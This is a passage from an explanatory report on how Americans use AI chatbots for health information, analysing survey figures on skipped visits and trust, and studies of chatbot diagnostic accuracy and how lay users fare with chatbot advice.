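Counting people who had no reason to see a provider also lowers the 14%. If 60 of every 100 recent users had no such reason, the 14 who skipped a visit would be 35% of the remaining 40. Gallup hasn't published a figure for only those users who were deciding whether to go.

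### What KFF's follow-up figures measure

KFF found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider (margin of error ±6 points). Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional (±8 points).

Journalists can easily reverse these figures. KFF's news release, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), gives the shares who did *not* follow up, 42% for physical health and 58% for mental health. The shares who did follow up are 58% for physical health and 42% for mental health, so the same two numbers appear in both documents with opposite meanings.

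Not following up is different from skipping a visit because of AI. The table shows how five imaginary people would answer both surveys, if they answered literally:

| What happened | Followed up (KFF) | Skipped a visit because of AI (West Health-Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| He asks about a bruise, never meant to see a doctor and doesn't | No | No |
| She asks about a cough and keeps her appointment | Yes | No |
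| He asks about back pain, cancels his appointment and recovers | No | Yes |
| She does the same, but the pain returns and she sees a doctor three weeks later | Yes | Yes |
| He can't afford a visit and asks AI instead | No | No |

The man with the bruise is part of KFF's 42%, although staying at home did him no harm. The woman whose pain returned followed up, but AI may have delayed her care. Some of KFF's respondents had already seen a doctor before they asked AI, for example for a blood test whose results they wanted explained, and may not have needed to go back.

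KFF also reports that 21% of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults. Since 36% of adults under 30 had asked, 58% of the young users (21/36) didn't follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. Young adults seem both more likely to ask and less likely to see a doctor afterwards, though the number of young users in the poll must be small.

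The results for mental health are different. Sixteen percent of adults under 30 asked AI about it and didn't follow up, more than twice the share of people 50 and older, mainly because more of the younger group asked. Among the 28% of adults under 30 who asked, 57% didn't follow up, almost the same as the 58% for users of all ages.

### What a skipped visit can mean

A skipped visit may have been unnecessary. West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* reports that when people were asked whether AI had ever helped them avoid an unnecessary medical test or procedure, 19% said yes, 64% no and 17% were not sure. This is only indirect evidence about visits, because the question was about tests and procedures and covered any time, not just the past 30 days. Patients also can't easily tell whether a test they never had was unnecessary. Someone whom AI wrongly reassured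 might also say yes, at least until their illness got worse.

A skipped visit may also have been only a delayed one. A visit postponed from the last day of Gallup's 30-day period to the following week could count as skipped. None of these surveys measures how long people waited or whether waiting harmed them. AI may also have led some people to see a doctor sooner: 22% said it had helped them catch a health issue earlier, while 59% said it hadn't and 19% were not sure.

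Questions about visits also do not cover every way AI can displace care, because a patient can see a doctor repeatedly and still refuse the recommended treatment. Scientific American describes a 75-year-old Seattle man who died of a treatable type of leukaemia. He had reportedly refused treatment because of AI-generated evidence that wrongly suggested he had a rare complication.

Without AI, people who can't afford a doctor or get an appointment might have received no care at all. Read literally, Gallup's wording excludes them from the 14%, because they would not "otherwise" have seen a provider. But a respondent who wanted to see one might still say yes. Bob Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, raised the problem with Axios by asking, "without it, what would you have done?" Respondents have to guess the answer when they already know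 how the illness turned out.

### Visits that AI adds

The 14% covers only lost visits, but AI can also lead people to see a doctor when they would otherwise have stayed home. In a test of ChatGPT Health described by Healthcare Brew (2026), the chatbot told 64% of nonurgent patients to take steps such as scheduling an appointment, although they only needed rest. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT for health.

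One survey asked about both directions. The insurance seller eHealth commissioned it in May 2026, and EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* gives the results for people who use AI for health guidance:

- 37% said AI's advice led them not to get care.
- 30% said it led them to get care.
- 27% said it changed nothing.
- 6% said it led them to change something about care they were already receiving.

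eHealth's 37% is far above Gallup's 14%, but no 30-day limit appears in the published results, and "led them not to get care" could include people who had only been wondering whether to go. eHealth's press release, *Among insured Americans who use artificial intelligence (AI) for medical advice*, gives 36% instead of 37%. If 400 of the roughly 1,000 people surveyed used AI for health, the 7-point gap between "not get care" and "get care" would have a margin of error of about ±8 points, so the survey can't establish whether AI reduced the number of people seeking care overall. It does suggest that counting skipped visits captures only part of AI's effect.

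### Supplement or substitute

Raynes and Maese conclude that Americans use AI "mainly as a supplemental tool for their care". Their main evidence is the large share of recent users who research on their own before (59%) or after (56%) seeing a doctor. The 56% is stronger evidence because those users did see a doctor. Someone who does research before a visit may decide not to go, and KFF worded that reason as wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

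AI may also improve the visits people do make, which would support the view that it supplements doctors rather than replacing them. Nearly half of users (46% in Gallup's article, 47% in its data explorer) said AI had made them feel more confident talking with a provider or asking questions. Bobby Mukkamala, an ear, nose and throat doctor and president of the American Medical Association, likes it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions than they used to have". But he told the Associated Press that AI is "an assistant but not an expert" and that physicians need to be involved.

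*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) supports the point about confidence. The experiment, offered to 5,960 US adults, compared a basic chatbot with two versions of an AI agent designed to prepare patients for visits. People who used the specialised agents more often said they felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered immediately after the conversation, before they had asked a doctor their questions. Every participant used some kind of chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have felt without AI.

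The patients' accounts in the Associated Press story suggest more clearly than the statistics do that chatbots are replacing doctors. *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice*, The Star's version of the story, describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who consults ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor about symptoms from weight-loss injections. "It'll let me know if something's serious or not," she says. Surveys might not count a call she never makes as a skipped visit.

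Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week, uses AI to decide whether a problem justifies taking time off for an appointment. She also used it to understand her lab results after seeing an endocrinologist. The same person can therefore use AI both in place of doctor visits and alongside them, so a survey that assigns each person to only one of those groups would misclassify Wilson.

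Texas 2036 suggests that people may see AI as "a Substitute, Not a Supplement, for the Doctor". Under that heading, it cites KFF's finding that 92% of those who asked AI about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. This is weak evidence that AI replaces doctors, because a patient can be just as satisfied when a chatbot explains something her doctor said. KFF's follow-up figures are more relevant, but they don't show what people would have done without AI.

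Joe Daly, a managing partner at Gallup, says that some Americans may be using AI instead of going to a doctor's office, while many see it as a complement. The survey fits his description. Researching before or after a visit is much more common than skipping one, but even 5% of adults skipping a visit in one month is a large number of people. Tim Lash, president of the West Health Policy Center, worries less about the pace of AI than about health systems being too slow to guide its use.

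### Evidence from medical records

Records of actual visits don't depend on people's memory. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) linked chatbot logs to patient records at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June and early July 2025, patients made 12,498 online appointments with the doctors chosen for the experiment. For a random half of these bookings, patients received a link to a medical chatbot, on average about a day before the appointment.

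Access to the chatbot made no material difference to whether patients attended their appointments. But patients with access used it before only 17% of their visits, so this result rules out only a fairly large effect. Patients missed about 6.6% of appointments, and with some 6,250 bookings in each half of the experiment, a difference of up to about 0.9 percentage points could be due to chance. That is equivalent to about 5 points among actual users (0.9 divided by 17%). The experiment could easily have missed an effect if 4 in every 100 users had stayed home because of the chatbot.

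Patients with access to the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the same hospital within two weeks. Among those who used it, the difference was 7 points. The result is marginally significant. Chen and colleagues note that it may reflect a change in when people seek care rather than better health. Some patients may also have gone to another hospital, which these records wouldn't show.

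The chatbot had clearer effects on what happened during visits to this hospital. The share of visits with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share with diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%, while total spending stayed about the same. The chatbot had usually attached warnings to medicines but recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of the replies that discussed them.

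Everyone in the experiment had already booked a visit, so it can't measure how many people never book one because of AI. The setting also differs from the United States: patients book directly with specialists, 44% of those in the study were farmers, and many had little experience with digital technology.

According to Cheng's (2026) summary on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, Cotte and colleagues studied changes in what users of an AI symptom-assessment platform intended to do, and the care they actually sought. They concluded that the platform reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. This result doesn't necessarily apply to ChatGPT, because a general chatbot may work differently from a tool designed to assess symptoms.

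Studies that survey AI users only once provide weaker evidence. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) asked users of Ash, a mental health AI, how often they had seen various providers in the past six months. If frequent users see therapists less, the AI may have replaced some sessions, or people without a therapist may use it more.

A survey can also miss skipped visits because of who was asked. Phreesia's *How AI chatbots are reshaping patient health behavior* reports a survey of patients who had checked in for an appointment, which excluded anyone who stayed home that day because of a chatbot.

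Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that researchers still know "next to nothing" about patients who use these tools on their own initiative.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers can't stop a comparison group from using ChatGPT, but they can randomly encourage some people to use a chatbot and compare everyone's later care. A convincing study would work like this:

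1. Recruit adults who agree to share their conversations with chatbots and their records from every provider they see, not just one hospital.
2. Offer a random half free access to a chatbot, before they have booked any appointment.
3. When people with access start a conversation about a symptom, ask what they would do without the chatbot. This puts Wachter's question to them before they know how things turn out.
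4. Count visits in both groups for at least a year, including emergency visits, so that a postponed visit doesn't look like an avoided one.
5. Have clinicians who don't know which group a patient was in judge whether any care came too late.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 30% of the comparison group see a provider in a given month, and the offer raises chatbot use by 17 percentage points, as in Sichuan. If 14% of the additional users skip their only visit that month, the share seeing a provider would fall by 2.4 points (14% of 17). Researchers would need about 5,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If AI also prompted visits by people who otherwise wouldn't have seen a provider, and they numbered half of those who skipped, the net fall would be 1.2 points and each group would need about 23,000 people.

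Insurance claims would be the easiest records to get, but they leave out uninsured people, who may more often have only AI to turn to for advice. The researchers would have to recruit uninsured people separately, perhaps through community clinics and emergency rooms, and interview those who saw no medical professional.

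## How good the advice is, and whether people trust it too much or too little

Whether a skipped visit does harm depends largely on whether the chatbot's advice was right and whether the person understood it. Researchers test medical AI in three quite different ways:

- An AI model reads a written case and names a diagnosis.
- An AI system investigates a simulated case, asking questions and ordering tests before it names a diagnosis.
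- An ordinary person describes a health problem to a chatbot and then decides what to do.

The 2026 headlines about AI beating doctors came from tests in which AI worked without a patient. Only tests in which ordinary people use a chatbot resemble how people get medical advice from one. In a large experiment of this kind, people who had a chatbot did no better than those who didn't.

### Written cases

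In 2025, Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 general-purpose language models, the software behind chatbots, on 29 standardised cases. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. They received the cases in stages, and medical students scored their answers against a reference manual. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time.

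The models did poorly at an earlier step, the differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) explains that the overall score is the area of a polygon with one corner for each of five kinds of clinical reasoning, so a model with excellent final diagnoses still loses points for weak differentials.

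Someone at home with a new symptom is at that earlier step. By the time a case file points to one disease, a doctor has usually examined the patient and ordered tests. For a person with a sudden headache, the most useful thing a chatbot can do at the start is mention the rare, dangerous cause along with the common, harmless ones.

Another 2026 study, published in *Science*, used records of 76 real emergency patients. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early cases. With so few patients, that figure has a margin of error of about ±11 points. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but objected to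 a press release about doctors' "emergency room decisions", pointing out that o1 had given a second opinion on paper and had not managed any patients.

### Cases the AI has to investigate

In October 2026 Microsoft published a harder test in *Science*, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, had to find the diagnosis in 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and in a separate set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

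| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very difficult, physicians using textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Very difficult, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the difficult cases, the system was 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians when they could look things up and 3.8 times as accurate when they could not. The first ratio is fairer, since doctors can look things up at work. The physicians were also generalists working alone, whereas in a hospital such cases usually go to specialists or teams.

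MAI-DxO works differently from a consumer chatbot. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that runs a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask about the patient's history and which physical examination findings matter. It then orders tests, revises its hypotheses based on the results, and orders more tests if necessary.

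In Microsoft's simulation, the system got an answer to every question it asked and a result for every test it ordered. A person asking ChatGPT about stomach pain decides what to mention, may not know which symptoms matter, and can't get a scan through the chatbot. Microsoft scored the system on its diagnoses, but people at home more often need to know whether to go to hospital right away.

The study is still relevant to consumer chatbots because the orchestrator accounts for only part of the result. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Users can therefore get some of that diagnostic ability from general-purpose models if they supply the right information.

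AI does worse in some simulations. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts on simulated psychiatric patients. On objective measures of clinical competence, the best medical model scored an average of 27 percentage points below the trainees and 37 below the experts. The best models matched or beat the experts on ratings of expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and the suitability of treatment, but they were worse at interviewing. That weakness matters because people who use a chatbot need it to draw out the right information as well as diagnose from it.

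Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO in conditions closer to real use, in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The company hasn't given a start date.

### Ordinary people with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when people without medical training consult AI. Between August and October 2024 the team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults through the online research platform Prolific. The experiment worked like this:

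1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday situations, such as a bad headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. The five levels were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance.
2. Four other doctors read the scenarios and listed the conditions that could explain each one.
3. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service (NHS).
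4. Each participant read up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on the doctors' list.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when working alone |
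|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models did much worse. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

People with a chatbot and people without one did about equally well at choosing the right level of care, and both tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Across all the groups, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 600 answers per group, the study could have missed a difference of about 5 points, but a large benefit from any of the three chatbots is unlikely.

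The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a journalist who reported this as "76% more likely" would be wrong. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, their odds were 0.5. Multiplying by 1.76 gives 0.88, which corresponds to a success rate of 47%. The control group was therefore about 40% more likely to succeed (47 divided by 33).

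### Where the exchange failed

On average, the models would have named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 conversations if they had seen the whole scenario. They actually named one in about 69, and participants included one in their final answer in at most 34. More useful information was therefore lost between the chatbot's reply and the participant's answer than between the scenario and the chatbot's reply.

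Part of the first loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the opening message in 16 of them left out some necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the chatbot little room to suggest anything else.

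The chatbots made mistakes too. In two conversations, the chatbot first answered correctly, then added wrong suggestions after the user gave more details. One chatbot advised a participant in Britain to call an incomplete US phone number and also "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

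The second loss occurred because people had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants chose for their final answers, 39% were on the list, which is barely better than they would have done by copying every suggestion.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) blames the risk on chatbots' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information". The experiment supports that explanation but also shows that it is incomplete, because people often left a relevant condition out of their answers even when a chatbot had named it.

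### Why better test scores may not help users

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these failures. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but in several cases they scored over 80% on a topic for which fewer than 20% of the participants' answers were right.

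The researchers then replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right level of care 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. They were also far more uniform, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they were right about the level of care either every time or never. Their scores on naming conditions had no relationship to those of real participants. These differences are a reason for caution about any test that uses simulated patients, even one in which the AI does badly.

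All three models are now old, and current ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, though they say it's unclear whether gains on medical tests will carry over to real users. A newer chatbot could reduce the first loss by asking better follow-up questions, as MAI-DxO shows AI can do. It could reduce the second by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list. But a model with a higher exam score won't necessarily do either.

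Repeating the experiment with 2026 models would be the most useful next step. If 43% of the control group again chose the right level of care, 600 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 51%. The control group would be harder to arrange than in 2024, because people who search the web for symptoms now often get an AI summary. Researchers would have to decide whether to block the summaries for a cleaner comparison or leave them in for a more realistic one.

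The scenarios also differ from real illness. Participants weren't in pain or frightened, and they read a description that included every important symptom. A sick person can notice new symptoms and answer questions the scenario didn't cover, but may also panic or downplay a symptom. The ten scenarios covered mostly common conditions, so the results could differ for rare ones. The experiment compared chatbots with search engines and websites, so it didn't test how participants would have done if they had called a doctor.

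### Advice on how urgent a problem is

A chatbot can send someone who only needs rest to a doctor, or reassure someone who needs an ambulance. In the test reported by Healthcare Brew, ChatGPT Health advised 64% of nonurgent patients to take steps such as booking an appointment. That figure covers only unnecessary caution, and doesn't show how often the chatbot played down an emergency, which is the more dangerous mistake.

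A single accuracy score can hide which kind of error a chatbot makes. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a symptom and 50 of them have an emergency. A chatbot that tells everyone to stay at home is right 95% of the time but misses all 50 emergencies. One that sends everyone to hospital misses none, but it is right only 5% of the time and would overwhelm the hospital. Readers of a test of urgency advice therefore need two separate figures, the share of emergencies missed and the share of non-emergencies sent to hospital.

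OpenAI's objection that the test didn't reflect normal use is reasonable, because people don't describe their symptoms the way a prepared case does. But a more realistic test won't necessarily make a chatbot look better. In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o chose the right level of care about 65% of the time on its own, but people using it chose correctly less than 45% of the time.

In the Oxford experiment, participants who used chatbots didn't rate their problems as significantly more urgent than the control group did, so it isn't clear that advice this cautious sends more people to doctors. Bean and colleagues still recommend monitoring whether it does, since companies have an incentive to make general chatbots cautious.

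### Unsafe answers, harm and benefit

In April 2026, Jiang, Wang and colleagues put 53 questions about the outlook for lung cancer patients to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao (*Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, 2026). Five experts, who didn't know which chatbot had written which answer, scored all 265 answers. The share of safe answers differed between the chatbots by more than chance would explain, and was highest for Gemini.

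Gallup's single "AI" row therefore covers products of different quality. Jiang and colleagues asked each question only once, in standard English and without follow-up, so their ranking may not hold for longer conversations. Such ratings also can't show what a patient would do after reading the answer.

Acting on a bad answer can cause serious harm. In 2025, Eichenberger and colleagues described a man who consulted ChatGPT because he wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He then replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with a bromide salt and poisoned himself. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) concludes from the timeline that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to newer models, and described GPT-5 as better at health questions and more likely to flag serious concerns.

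The bromide case partly resembles the Oxford conversations. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so a reply that is sensible for one purpose can be dangerous for another, and a doctor would have asked the man why he wanted to know.

A case like this proves that harm can happen, but not how often. Doctors publish the unusual cases, and nobody counts the people who asked a similar question and got a good answer. The same applies to stories about patients whose chatbot found a disease that several doctors had missed.

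Randomised trials are better evidence of benefit, but so far they have found only modest benefits. The specialised agents in the US experiment made people feel better prepared for a visit. Neither that experiment nor the one in Sichuan showed that patients became healthier.

### Trust depends on the answer options

Two surveys of people who had used AI for health seem to disagree about how much they trust it. Raynes and Maese report that 33% of recent AI health users trust the information (including 4% who trust it strongly), 33% neither trust nor distrust it, and 34% distrust it. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health in the past year trust it to provide reliable health information.

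The 36-point gap is far larger than chance can explain. The margin of error is about ±3 points for Gallup's figure and ±6 for KFF's.

Much of it probably comes from the answer options. Gallup let people say that they neither trust nor distrust AI. KFF offered "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", with no middle option, so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side. The table shows how Gallup's result would change if its middle third had also had to choose:

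| Share of Gallup's middle group choosing "trust" | Total who trust AI | Remaining gap to KFF's 69% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 36 points |
| Half | About 50% | About 19 points |
| Two-thirds | 55% | 14 points |
| All | 66% | 3 points |

If the middle group split evenly, the missing option would explain almost half of the gap. It may explain more, because "a fair amount" is an easy answer for someone who finds a chatbot useful but wouldn't rely on it completely.

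The two groups of users also differ. Gallup's counts use over 30 days instead of a year, and it includes people who had only read AI search summaries or asked about diet and exercise. Some of these people may distrust summaries they never asked to see.

A news story can use either figure if the wording matches it. A story reporting that "a third of recent users trust AI's health information" also needs to mention that another third took no position, or readers will assume that two-thirds distrust it.

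### Users and everyone else

Among adults who had not used AI for physical health, only 18% trusted it for health information, according to KFF. Combining the two groups gives the figure for all adults:

0.29 × 69% + 0.71 × 18% = 33%

Health Populi's *consumers using ai for health* (2026) similarly reports that one-third of all US adults trust AI for physical health and 23% trust it for mental health. Trust in AI for mental health is also higher among users (62%) than among other adults (16%).

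Some people probably come to trust chatbots after a good experience with one, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to ask it about their health. One survey can't separate these two explanations for the link between use and trust.

Trust may have risen slightly since 2024, when Presiado and colleagues found that 29% of adults trusted chatbots to provide reliable health information. But chance could produce a rise of about 4 points between two samples of these sizes. In 2024, more adults trusted chatbots on practical tasks such as cooking (54%) and on technology (48%) than on health, and fewer trusted them on politics (19%).

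Another pair of KFF figures can't be used to show a much faster rise, because they cover different groups. In 2024, KFF reported that 36% of AI users trusted chatbots' answers about health. That group included everyone who used AI for anything, even those who would never ask it about a symptom. The 69% from 2026, almost twice as high, covers only people who had used AI for physical health.

### The reported fall from 64% to 55%

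Some articles report that trust in medical AI is falling. MacKenzie's *Two Polls Find Declining Trust In and Use of AI* describes a drop in patients' trust from 64% in 2024 to 55% a year later. The figures come from the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, and according to CIDRAP, the question was actually about whether AI can make some health processes more efficient.

That isn't the same as trust, because someone can believe that AI will speed up appointment booking and still not trust its advice about chest pain, or the reverse. The 9-point fall is probably real, since its margin of error is about ±5 points if both samples had about 1,000 people. In the same poll, the share open to AI being part of their care fell from 52% to 42%. That question is closer to trust, but it concerns care from doctors and hospitals, not a chatbot that patients choose to use at home.

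MacKenzie's article also compares figures that measure different things. It says 95% of adults trust healthcare providers for accurate advice, "compared to 36% using social media and 22% using AI chatbots". The 95% is a rating by people who get health information from providers, while the other two figures are shares of adults who use a source. CIDRAP's account of the Pew survey allows a proper comparison, in which the people who use each source rate its accuracy:

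| Source of health information | Share of its users who call it accurate |
|---|---|
| Healthcare providers | 95% |
| Websites of major medical organisations | 90% |
| People with a similar health condition | 86% |
| AI chatbots | 76% |
| Social media | 51% |

Chatbots come well below doctors but well above social media. MacKenzie's version puts them last.

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

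Most people who use AI for health say it helps them. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 47% of chatbot health users called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% called it not too or not at all helpful. A reporter could accurately write either that 95% find chatbots helpful or that fewer than half find them very helpful.

KFF found that 92% of people who asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied. For mental health, the figures were 85% and 27%. The difference in the share who were very satisfied could be due to chance, since only 234 people answered for mental health and 407 for physical health.

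None of these ratings measures accuracy, because most people never find out whether the advice was right. Many illnesses go away on their own. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a headache, 10 of them have something dangerous, and a chatbot tells everyone to rest. The other 990 get better, so as many as 99% of users could be satisfied even though the chatbot missed all 10 dangerous cases.

People also judge an answer by its clarity, speed and tone, which are easier to assess than its medical content. Two participants in the Oxford experiment seem to have relied on the chatbot because it came across as human, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Surveys of current users may also leave out people who stopped asking chatbots because they found them useless.

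Reports of unsafe advice have the same weakness. Eleven percent of recent AI health users told Gallup that an AI tool had recommended something they thought was unsafe. That would be about 11 million people if there are 100 million recent users. In the West Health-Gallup figures, 68% said this had never happened and 20% weren't sure.

The true share could be higher or lower. People won't report dangerous advice that sounds sensible, and some may have rejected good advice because it worried them. The 11% also isn't an error rate, because the question was whether this had *ever* happened. Someone who received one bad answer out of 200 counts the same as someone whose only answer was bad.

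### Too much trust or too little

Survey figures on trust can't show whether people trust chatbots too much, because the right amount of trust depends on the task and the published questions are about health information in general. Trusting a chatbot to explain what "benign" means in a lab report is different from trusting it to rule out a heart attack.

What people do with the advice is more informative than how much they say they trust it. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI, and only 4% strongly trusted it. So at least 10% of recent users, or about 10 million people, skipped a visit without strongly trusting AI. Low reported trust doesn't guarantee caution. Some people may have acted on advice they half believed because the problem seemed minor or a visit was expensive.

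Other users felt that AI's health information was as reliable as what a provider would tell them. When KFF asked people why they had used AI for health, 18% called this a major reason, and 65% called it a major or minor reason.

A later KFF survey, from May 2026, found that most people who use AI or social media for health are confident they can tell true information from false, and KFF suggests this may be why few of them check it. The Oxford experiment gives little support for that confidence. Participants followed some wrong suggestions and ignored many right ones, so they trusted the chatbot too much in some cases and too little in others. Telling them all to trust it less would have led them to follow fewer wrong suggestions but ignore more right ones.

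Researchers could measure whether people trust chatbots too much or too little by recording how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. If a group follows 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, its trust is high but doesn't protect it from bad advice. A group that follows 80% of the correct answers but only 20% of the wrong ones benefits from the chatbot, even if its members tell a pollster that they neither trust nor distrust AI.
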